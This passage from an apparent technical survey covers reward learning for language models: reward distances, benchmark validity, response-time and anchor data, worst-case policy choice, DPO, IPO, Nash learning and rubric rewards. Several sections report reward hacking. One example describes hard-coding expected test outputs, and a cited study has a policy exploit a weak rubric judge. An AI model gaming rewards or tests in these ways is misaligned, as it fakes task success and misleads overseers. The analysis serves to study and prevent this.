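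Even a perfect causal analysis would not remove a bias that all raters share, such as overrating confident answers, because the bias influences their preferences. A reward that ignores length can also be wrong if users value brevity for its own sake.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who know the true reward can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor method, because equivalent rewards can have very different numbers. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that remove the harmless differences first. One version has three steps:

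1. Choose any fixed policy and compute its value V in each state. Replace the reward of each action with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′). This removes potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide by the overall size of the result, which removes scaling.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards.

The earlier example with Start, Middle and End shows the difference. The original rewards were 0 from Start to Middle, 10 from Middle to End and 8 from Start to End, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the fixed policy goes through Middle, the first step turns these rewards into 0, 0 and −1.

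| Learned rewards | Ordinary distance from the original | STARC distance | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 5 and 6 | 5.9 | 0 | Through Middle, as in the original |
| 0, 10 and 12 | 4 | 2 | Direct |

The first learned reward comes from potential shaping, and the second from mistaking an expert's impatience for a preference for the direct route. The second is closer to the true reward by the ordinary distance, even though it reverses the decision. The STARC distance from the true reward is 0 for the first and 2, the maximum, for the second.

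Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two rewards gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret from optimising one instead of the other. The bounds cover imperfect policies as well as optimal ones. Any other distance that gives both bounds must be within constant factors of STARC. EPIC, an older distance that doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, provides neither bound on regret as they define it.

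A STARC distance applies only to the environment used to compute it. The true and learned rewards for grabbing a glass have a distance of 0 in the simulation because they differ there only by redistribution. EPIC has a related weakness, since its result depends on which states and actions the comparison covers. In one of Tien and colleagues' tests, a reward learned from noisy preferences had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward on the training data than one learned from perfect preferences (0.136 against 0.165), but a larger distance on the behaviour that training produced (0.164 against 0.130).

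The main limitation of reward distances is that they require a true reward for comparison, and a developer who has only human preferences does not have one. They are therefore most useful for testing a learning method on tasks with a known reward before applying the method elsewhere.

### Judging the trained policy afresh

A developer without a true reward can train a policy on the learned reward and ask people to judge what it does. This makes rare errors in the learned reward easier to find, because training makes the answers that the reward overrates more common. In the opening example, it takes about 1,000 samples on average to find the terrible answer using the starting policy. A set of 20 samples has a 94% chance of including it after training with a penalty weight of 1.

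Bad results can come from the reward or from the training algorithm. If the learned reward went up while people's judgements got worse, the reward is at fault. If the learned reward hardly rose, training may have failed, and the test provides little evidence about the reward. Another useful check, which Tien and colleagues used, is to score a policy already known to be good. If the learned reward ranks that policy below a visibly worse one, the reward is wrong, whatever happened in training.

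*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of rewards that track a robot's progress through a task, cautions that better policy performance does not by itself show that the reward is faithful. The policy may have stopped improving before it began to exploit the reward's errors, and a stronger algorithm or a longer run could still produce a policy that does.

| Test | What it catches | What it can miss | What it needs |
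|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Poor fit to the raters, too little data, a reversed sign | Errors on rare or new answers, biases that raters share | New votes |
| Changing one feature of an answer | Reliance on that feature, or indifference to something that matters | Features nobody thought to change | Edits whose proper effect is clear |
| STARC distance | Any change in how the reward ranks policies in one environment | Failures in other environments | The true reward and the transition probabilities |
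| Fresh judgements of the trained policy | Errors that training has exploited | Errors on untested prompts, flaws that raters can't see | A training run and new votes |

### How well benchmarks predict results after training

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose one by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% on these.

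Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N performance, where the reward model chose the best of 16 answers. The scores were much less predictive of results from training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, very low scores went with worse policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. High-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they came from a different base model than the policy did. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

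Part of the difference may be that best-of-N sampling chooses only among answers that the starting policy already gives. In the opening example, best-of-16 sampling picks the terrible answer 1.6% of the time, while full optimisation without a penalty produces it every time. Accuracy on ordinary answers therefore predicts the results of best-of-16 sampling better than those of long training. The variance of the rewards, discussed earlier, also affects training but not best-of-N sampling.

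Work from 2026 mostly confirms that accuracy alone is a poor predictor. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of markedly different quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with how they rank when used for best-of-N or PPO. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for two other benchmarks. All of these figures could have come from a comparison of only six reward models, and if they did, the differences could easily be due to chance.

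Checking more than the final choice may give better measures. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, and counts a choice as correct only if the reasons are also sound. On one benchmark, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with results after training, while plain accuracy predicted them weakly. Shang and colleagues instead give more weight to ranking errors that are likely to harm the particular policy being trained. Their measures usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was weak in some cases.

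Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model directly. This avoids the mismatch that hurt the paper's PPO runs, but the new reward model then needs its own tests.

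## Adding data to narrow down the reward, or hedging

When tests show that a learned reward is wrong, collecting more votes of the same kind may not correct it, because several rewards can fit those votes equally well. A developer can instead collect a different kind of data that distinguishes between those rewards, or choose a policy that performs acceptably under all of them.

### What decision times add to votes

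People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and labelling software can record the time at almost no cost. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, estimate rewards from choices and times together. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a rater gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap r between A and B, with random noise on top. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. This gives

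chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a consistency b of 2a, so raters with a higher barrier take longer and make fewer mistakes. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(ar), and therefore

average choice / average time = r / a

If the barrier is constant, this ratio gives every reward gap up to a common scale. Three raters who all choose A 73.1% of the time show what happens when the barrier varies:

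| Barrier | Reward gap | Average time | Average choice / average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 0.125 |

A developer can't distinguish these raters from their votes alone. Adding response times makes this possible, but a developer who assumed the same barrier for everyone would think the first gap was 16 times the third, when it is only 4 times as large. With enough repeated choices from each rater, the developer could avoid this error by multiplying the log-odds, which give ar, by the ratio, which gives r/a, to get r². This still assumes the evidence is equally noisy for every rater.

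Response times help most when nearly everyone chooses the same answer. The next table shows how many comparisons of one pair are needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1, using the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues with a barrier of 1.

| Reward gap | Raters who choose the better answer | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
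| 0.5 | 73.1% | 127 | 108 |
| 3 | 99.8% | about 10,000 | about 300 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | about 4 million | 600 |

Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Adding response times to the choice data reduces the error's growth with the size of the rewards from exponential to polynomial.

Most datasets contain each pair only once, so nobody can observe its average time. The method first makes rough estimates of the rewards and average times, then fits the final reward with a loss that is insensitive to small errors in those estimates. A small error changes the final reward by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error.

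In one experiment with an unknown barrier, adding decision times halved the mean squared error of the learned reward, from 20.2 to 10.1, at the highest barrier tested. The loss from picking the worse of two options fell less, from 0.376 to 0.309, because choosing the better option requires only knowing which has the higher reward. The team also tested the method on pairs of images but simulated every decision time with the drift-diffusion formula, so the results apply to people only if people behave as the formula predicts.

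Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use the same ratio in a method that also covers other models of decision-making. They applied it to an experiment in which people chose between money sooner and money later. After training on 100 choices from each person, the method predicted 40 other choices with an average error rate of 6%, better than a model trained on choices alone. Its estimates also made people look more patient than estimates from choices alone.

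Those choices were short and uniform. With essays, people spend much of the recorded time reading. Suppose reading adds one unit to the recorded times for the gaps of 0.5 and 3 in the table. The ratios fall to 0.24 and 0.75, so the larger gap looks about three times as large as the smaller one instead of six times. A developer can subtract a constant reading time, and the method tolerates small errors in that constant, but reading time varies with the text.

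Response times also can't reveal a flaw that raters never notice. The flaw doesn't affect their comparison, so they take as long as they would to choose between two equally good answers.

### Ranking strengths without a formula for time

*ResponseRank* assumes much less about response time. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as all those by one rater, and ranks them from fastest to slowest within each group. It then fits rewards so that faster choices tend to have larger reward gaps. Grouping by rater avoids comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. The method assumes only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within each group, not how much stronger.

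Ranking how strongly raters prefer one answer to another gives more information than ranking the answers alone. Suppose raters prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer B to C. The reward for B is then below the midpoint between the rewards for A and C, so an even chance of A or C is better than B for certain. Choices between single answers would not show whether that gamble is better, even if raters made no errors. Under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of preference strengths determines the rewards up to scale and an additive constant.

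With simulated raters who worked at different speeds, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model. A rival method that used a fixed formula for time and ignored the differences in speed did worse than Bradley–Terry, which used no times.

The researchers tested real decision times from MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' preferences between texts, and found that ranking by time performed poorly. They suspect the times were uninformative because raters also had to state how strong each preference was and justify it.

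Ranking comparisons by how much four raters agreed worked better, raising the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points. It also matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking raters whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Measuring agreement requires several votes on each pair, and agreement reflects strength of preference only if raters want similar things. In the earlier example with ten raters, agreement is low even though four of them care a great deal.

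Developers who try this method should also train on shuffled times for comparison. In the MultiPref experiments, even random rankings gave higher accuracy than the main Bradley–Terry baseline on MultiPref's own test set, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. The improvement did not carry over to RewardBench 2.

### Rating answers against two fixed standards

Comparisons reveal differences between answers to one prompt, but not whether any of them is good. Ratings against a fixed standard can fill this gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, combine the two kinds of data in a model where the value of an answer varies around a mean r with a standard deviation s, its spread. A large spread can represent disagreement among raters. If the values follow a normal distribution, with Φ for its cumulative curve,

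chance of preferring A to B = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Adding a constant to both means does not change the preference probabilities, and neither does doubling every mean and every spread. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant and its own scale.

Two anchors remove this freedom. Suppose raters also say whether each answer is at least acceptable, which sets a threshold of 0, and whether it is good, which sets a threshold of 1. The inverse of the normal curve turns each percentage into the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold, z₁ for the lower threshold and z₂ for the higher one. Then

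s = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = 0 + s · z₁

| Answer | At least acceptable | Good | z₁ | z₂ | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Raters comparing these answers directly would split evenly. The anchors show that both are good on average but A is more divisive, since 16% of raters find it unacceptable, compared with 2% for B. Anchors can also distinguish a medical question whose answers are all dangerous from a cooking question whose answers are all fine.

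This works only if raters apply the same thresholds to every prompt. If they demand more of medical advice than of recipes before calling an answer good, each prompt again has an unknown constant. Raters must also judge answers by the same values in both tasks.

With enough anchor ratings, comparisons are unnecessary for identification, though they can make the estimates more precise. In a simulation, the model with two anchors recovered both the means and the spreads, while models trained on preferences alone did not.

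Fang and colleagues also trained reward models on four datasets in which raters had disagreed. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the MultiPref data, the results were:

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Mean and spread, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

The improvement on RewardBench was large, but the anchored model scored below Bradley–Terry on PPE-P, a second benchmark. Anchored models did better on both benchmarks with some of the other datasets. Even with half the anchor labels, they beat nearly all the alternatives.

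These experiments are weaker evidence for the identification argument than they appear. The anchor labels came from a language model or another reward model rather than from people. The model gave each answer a single score, and the researchers divided the scores at two thresholds. These labels contain a strong outside model's information about quality, which the other reward models did not receive. They also contain no direct information about how much people disagree, so the learned spread may partly reflect how hard the outside model's score is to predict. A better test would have several people rate each answer, or at least give the Bradley–Terry model the same outside scores.

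### Watching the same person in several environments

For agents that act over many steps, changing the environment can reveal more about a person's reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in demonstrations. Representational ambiguity covers changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour in any environment, such as scaling it or, in tasks that never end, adding a constant to every state's reward. It also covers the zero reward, which fits any behaviour. The remaining ambiguity is experimental, and observing the same expert in well-chosen environments can remove it.

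Suppose A is worth 1, C is worth 0, and B is somewhere in between. A flawless expert chooses between going to B and taking a gamble that leads to A with a known probability and to C otherwise, and then stays wherever it ends up. If the expert chooses B when the probability is 50%, B is worth at least 0.5. If the same expert takes the gamble at 75%, B is worth at most 0.75. Each new environment can halve the range, so ten of them can narrow it to about 0.001. If the expert made even one mistake, the search would continue in the wrong half of the range.

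Amin and Singh prove that when the experimenter can create any environment, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. A psychologist who can rebuild a maze for a mouse has some of this freedom. When the experimenter must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step is nearly optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, with the aim of doing well on new ones instead of only copying behaviour in familiar ones.

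With the noisily rational experts that Cao and colleagues study, two discount factors can do the same job. In the earlier example with Start, Middle and End, let x be the reward for the step from Start to Middle, y for Middle to End and z for the direct step. With b = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expert takes the route through Middle 2.7 times as often as the direct one. With a discount factor of 0.5, the direct route is 20 times as common. In log-odds,

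x + 0.9y − z = 1

x + 0.5y − z = −3

Subtracting gives 0.4y = 4, so y is 10, and z is 8 more than x. Either discount factor alone would have left y unknown. Adding a constant to both x and z still changes nothing, because this small environment has too little variety to determine that constant.

The equations also show why the two situations must differ substantially. An error of 0.1 in one of the log-odds changes y by 0.25 here, but if the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the same error would change y by 10.

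None of this removes the free constant for each prompt when a language model gives a single answer, because the task has only one step and discounting never applies. Developers could still use gambles by asking raters whether they would prefer answer B or a random draw between A and C.

### Why a second source may add little

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable data sources always leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone (Theorem 4.1). Two sources are incomparable if each can separate some pair of rewards that the other cannot. For example, noisy comparisons can reveal the difference in reward between two answers, while a like button shows which answers have a reward above 0.

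| Reward for A | Reward for B | Gap | Liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | A only |
| 1 | −3 | 4 | A only |

Comparisons can't separate the first two rows, and likes can't separate the last two, but together they separate all three.

The theorem doesn't show that the remaining ambiguity is small or harmless. Skalse and colleagues add that most data sources appear to be ambiguous in similar ways within a fixed environment. For instance, unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories would reveal everything about the reward that demonstrations by a noisily rational expert reveal, though demonstrations may still be worth collecting when data are scarce. To reduce the ambiguity, Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments.

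Different kinds of data can also share errors. Raters who overrate confident answers will probably vote for them, decide faster in their favour and rate them as good. The votes, decision times and ratings would then all support the same wrong reward. A developer who suspects such a bias needs evidence from people or tests that don't share it.

### Choosing a policy that suits every candidate

Sometimes no further data are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, propose choosing with the remaining ambiguity in mind. They start from the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the data. For each possible choice x, they find the largest loss L that any of these rewards would imply, and then pick the choice for which this is smallest:

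best choice = arg min over x of [max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)]

Suppose an assistant finds old files on a user's computer. Two rewards fit all the comparisons collected so far. Under one, the user mainly wants a tidy disk, and under the other the user mainly wants to keep everything.

| Policy | Value if the user wants a tidy disk | Value if the user wants to keep everything | Largest loss |
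|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask first | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Leave the files | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The loss is the difference between a policy's value and the best value in the same column. Most existing methods, according to Lazzati and Metelli, pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and optimise it, so this assistant would either delete the files or leave them, and could lose 10. Asking first never loses more than 3. (Leaving the files at random one time in eleven, and asking otherwise, would reduce this to 2.7.)

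Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. A developer who can tolerate a loss of 3 can go ahead, while one who can't must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. The framework of Skalse and colleagues would show only that the two candidates lead to different policies, not how much that matters.

The safest reward to output may not fit the data. For example, averaging the two candidate rewards gives values of 5, 7.5 and 5. Training on this average leads the assistant to ask first, even though the average is not in the feasible set. Copying an expert exactly also hedges, because the copy earns the same return as the expert under every candidate reward.

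Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. In a small simulation, six pieces of feedback from an imaginary driver, Alice, left a feasible set in which her preference for the first policy ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes 0, so the feedback didn't determine which policy she preferred. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82, while a method that used an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

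The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward. Rob-ReL assumes every comparison is correct, so one mistaken vote can exclude the true reward. The result also depends on how large the rewards can be. If the data fix only the order of the options, the values for a user who wants to keep everything could be ten times as large and still fit the data. The largest losses would then be 100, 30 and 10, and the safest policy would be to leave the files. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by keeping the reward for each step between 0 and 1, but a developer has to decide whether that limit makes sense for the task.

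### Whether worst-case choice is too cautious

An unlikely candidate influences a worst-case choice as much as a likely one. Suppose other evidence suggests only a 5% chance that the user wants to keep everything. Deleting the files then has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with about 2.05 for asking first. Deleting has the lower expected loss whenever that chance is below 22%. Now suppose there is a third candidate, under which the user hates questions and doesn't mind what happens to the files. Under this candidate, asking is worth 0 and the other policies are worth 10. All three policies then have a largest loss of 10, so the method gives no reason to prefer any of them unless the assistant may choose at random.

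Lazzati and Metelli reply that their setting provides no probabilities, only the set of rewards that fit the data. This is a good reason not to invent precise probabilities. If two rewards predict exactly the same data, more of that data can never change their relative probability, so any weights must come from other knowledge or judgement. But developers often have such knowledge. For example, most people would be much more upset by lost files than by an unnecessary question, even if the comparisons don't settle this.

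A milder approach is to penalise uncertainty without assuming the worst. Fang and colleagues scored each answer by a low percentile of its estimated values instead of their mean. In the anchor example, the tenth percentile is −0.28 for answer A and 0.36 for answer B, so B, the less divisive answer, scores higher. In their best-of-N tests, using lower percentiles selected answers that a separate reward model rated more highly. This protects against answers with a wide spread of values, but the spread doesn't measure how many different rewards would fit the data.

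Worst-case choice makes most sense when every remaining candidate is credible and some losses are irreversible. It can also guide data collection, because we can choose the next question based on which candidates cause the largest losses. In the file example, one reliable comparison between deleting and leaving the files would rule out one of the two original candidates, which thousands of votes on cases where the candidates agree would not do.

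## Training without recovering a reward

The methods described so far recover a reward, or a set of candidate rewards, and then choose a policy. Developers can also train directly on people's votes, or write the reward by hand. Some of these methods don't assume that a true reward lies behind people's choices, while others still make that assumption implicitly.

### A policy that implies a reward

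Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on votes in a single stage. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another:

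r_A − r_B = β · log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β · log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))

Every policy therefore implies a reward gap between any two answers. DPO puts these gaps into the usual Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model so that the gaps fit the preference data.

In the earlier drift-penalty example, with β = 1, a reward gap of 1 raised A from 10% to 23%. DPO should also stop at 23% if 73.1% of raters prefer A to B. The implied rewards are then log(0.23 / 0.1) = 0.84 for A and log(0.77 / 0.9) = −0.16 for B, which differ by 1.

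DPO has no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the hidden reward that goes with it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a best-fitting reward exists, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same best policy, even when the votes do not follow Bradley–Terry. DPO therefore has the same problems as the standard fit, including that it relies on the Borda count and cannot detect biases that all raters share.

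The two methods can still give different results in practice. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' tests, the true reward was a classifier that scored film reviews for positive sentiment. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO for the same amount of drift, even when PPO trained on the true reward. DPO's advantage there came from easier optimisation, since no learned reward can be more accurate than the true one.

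Skipping the reward model also moves the identification problem into the policy. Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C, which the starting model gives equally often. Raters compare only A with B. The example concerns their own method, but DPO's loss likewise depends only on how training changes the ratio of A's probability to B's. If the best ratio is 2.7, a policy that gives A, B and C 49%, 18% and 33% of the time fits perfectly, and so does one that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90% of the time. The comparisons contain no evidence about C, so its final probability depends on how the network generalises and how training proceeds.

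### When every rater agrees

If all raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. DPO then pushes the probability of B towards zero, however large the drift penalty. Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with only one vote always looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected because reward models in practice don't fit the votes perfectly, which keeps the gaps finite.

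Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises

average chance of beating an answer from a fixed opponent − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The opponent is usually the policy that produced the answers raters compared. A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. Like DPO, IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each vote, its loss is

(log of the factor by which training multiplies the odds of chosen against rejected − 1 / (2β))²

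With β at 1, each vote pulls the odds towards 1.65 times their starting value and no further. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and every rater prefers A:

| Penalty weight β | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 52% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

The paper's experiments use only three or four answers, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it harms a language model.

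The bounded score hardly distinguishes a bad answer from a terrible one. Suppose a dull answer loses to a good one in 90% of votes, and a dangerous answer loses in 99.9%. If each is the only alternative to the good answer and β is 1, IPO multiplies the odds of the dull answer by 0.67 and of the dangerous one by 0.61. DPO multiplies them by 0.11 and 0.001. If the Bradley–Terry formula is roughly right, IPO discards useful information about how much worse the dangerous answer is.

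IPO also has a hidden reward, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out as the answer's average win rate against the starting model. Unlimited votes determine this number without a free constant, and it exists even when the votes form a cycle. IPO therefore doesn't need a true reward, but it does assume that win rates against that particular model are worth maximising.

The choice of opponent can determine which answer has the highest average win rate. In the earlier example with groups of 60% and 40%, A won 60% of votes against both B and C, while B won every vote against C. Against an opponent that gives the three answers equally often, B has an average win rate of 63% and A 57%, counting a tie as half a win. If the opponent gives only A and B, equally often, A leads by 55% to 45%.

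### A table of who beats whom

Nash learning from human feedback removes the single score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

Training without recovering a reward can be treated as a game between two policies. Each player can guarantee at least an even chance of winning by copying the other's best strategy, so the solution wins at least half the time against every rival. Game theorists call such a solution a Nash equilibrium, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the name von Neumann winner.

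No reward fits the earlier cycle, in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Always B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Always C | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any policy that always gives the same answer loses to one of the other answers two thirds of the time. An even mixture of A, B and C wins (50% + 33% + 67%) / 3 = 50% of the time against A, and the same calculation gives 50% against B and C. Since the even mixture ties with each answer, it also ties with every mixture of them.

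The solution changes gradually as the cycle becomes uneven. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time, the equilibrium policy gives A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40%. A has the highest average win rate, so a policy that maximises a fitted reward would always give A, which loses to C in 65% of votes. Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture better reflects the diversity of raters, and that tiny changes in the population can switch the reward-maximising policy from one answer to another. Their comparison leaves out the drift penalty, which would keep the RLHF policy close to the starting model when rewards are nearly equal, so small changes in the votes would have small effects.

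A preference model is also less sensitive to which pairs raters see. With unlimited data, its prediction for A against B is the share of raters who prefer A, however often they also compare A with C. In the example with groups of 60% and 40%, Nash learning always gives A because A beats both rivals, but the standard fit and IPO put B first when all pairs are equally common. However, a preference model has more to learn. A reward for 100 answers has 99 independent gaps, whereas a full preference table has 4,950 entries, most of which a network has to infer in practice.

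Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD to find the equilibrium. It repeatedly trains the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. A drift penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and they prove that Nash-MD converges to it in a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable probability.

In a text summarisation test judged by another language model, the best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time, while a policy trained only against the fixed starting model beat the same RLHF policy 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods separately and do not present the test as evidence that Nash learning is better than RLHF. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a simpler method in which the policy plays only against itself. This is equivalent to running IPO on newly generated answers, and the paper adds a step that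 makes it more stable.

Nash learning does not assume that one reward explains everyone's choices, but it still optimizes for raters' votes. If raters overlook a security hole and 51% of them choose the flawed program out of habit, the equilibrium without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy is to produce the flawed program every time. Nash learning also favors the majority even when the majority gains little and the minority loses a lot.

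Munos and colleagues point out that a policy can win more votes than another but earn less reward, even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Suppose one policy always gives an answer worth 3, and another gives an answer worth 10 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 4, but the first wins 57% of the votes. A developer choosing between them could not rely on win rates alone and would need to decide whether the size of a gain matters.

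### Rewards that a program checks

When a program computes the reward, for example by running tests on code, nobody has to infer it from people's choices, so the recovery claim isn't needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because the program gives the same score every time and the developer can work out what it encourages.

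The reward may still not match the task objective. If three tests check a sorting function, a program that stores the three expected outputs receives full reward without sorting anything. More training will not reveal the mistake, since the reward is exactly what the developer wrote, but adding hidden tests or reading some of the solutions might.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and must decide by how much. Checking correctness doesn't settle this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.001 per word. A policy that is right 90% of the time and uses 500 words scores 0.4, and one that is right 60% of the time and uses 100 words scores 0.5. Halving the penalty per word reverses the order, 0.65 to 0.55. The program calculates both scores perfectly but provides no evidence about which penalty is right,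 though comparisons between long correct answers and short wrong ones could provide it.

Liu and colleagues write that the main difficulty with human votes is estimating a hidden reward from noisy data. They add that a reward computed by a program has little noise, but correct answers may be so rare that training seldom finds one.

### Written rubrics

A rubric extends this approach to answers that no program can check. It lists weighted criteria for a prompt, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning side effects. An answer that meets the first two criteria earns 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats program-checked reward as the special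 case in which a program can check every criterion.

Developers can read a rubric, but the reward also depends on the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they had three leading language models check the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

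| Judge used in training | Wrong credits, medical | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge's own scores kept rising during this decline.

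*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, by contrast, describes post-training in its subtitle as "robust to erroneous rewards". The two claims can both be true if the effect depends on the kind of error. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours correct answers. But if a judge accepts every answer that mentions the right topic, the policy can learn to mention the topic without answering correctly.

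Some of the problem remained after training with the strong judge. Models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, but models that judged overall quality without it preferred the original one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that check whether an answer includes something, and a longer answer can meet more of these. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and all the judges were language models. Still, the results fit a simple explanation that the policy learned to satisfy a rubric that left out things that matter.

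Some methods derive the rubrics from votes, so they face the recovery problem again. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each pair of answers and checks whether each one supports the original vote. If the preferred answer is both longer and more accurate, a rubric about detail and one about accuracy can both pass. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge together to predict votes. These rubrics are easier to read than a neural network's score, but if two rewards fit the votes equally well, the votes don't determine which of them the rubrics should express.

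### Combining checks, rubrics and votes

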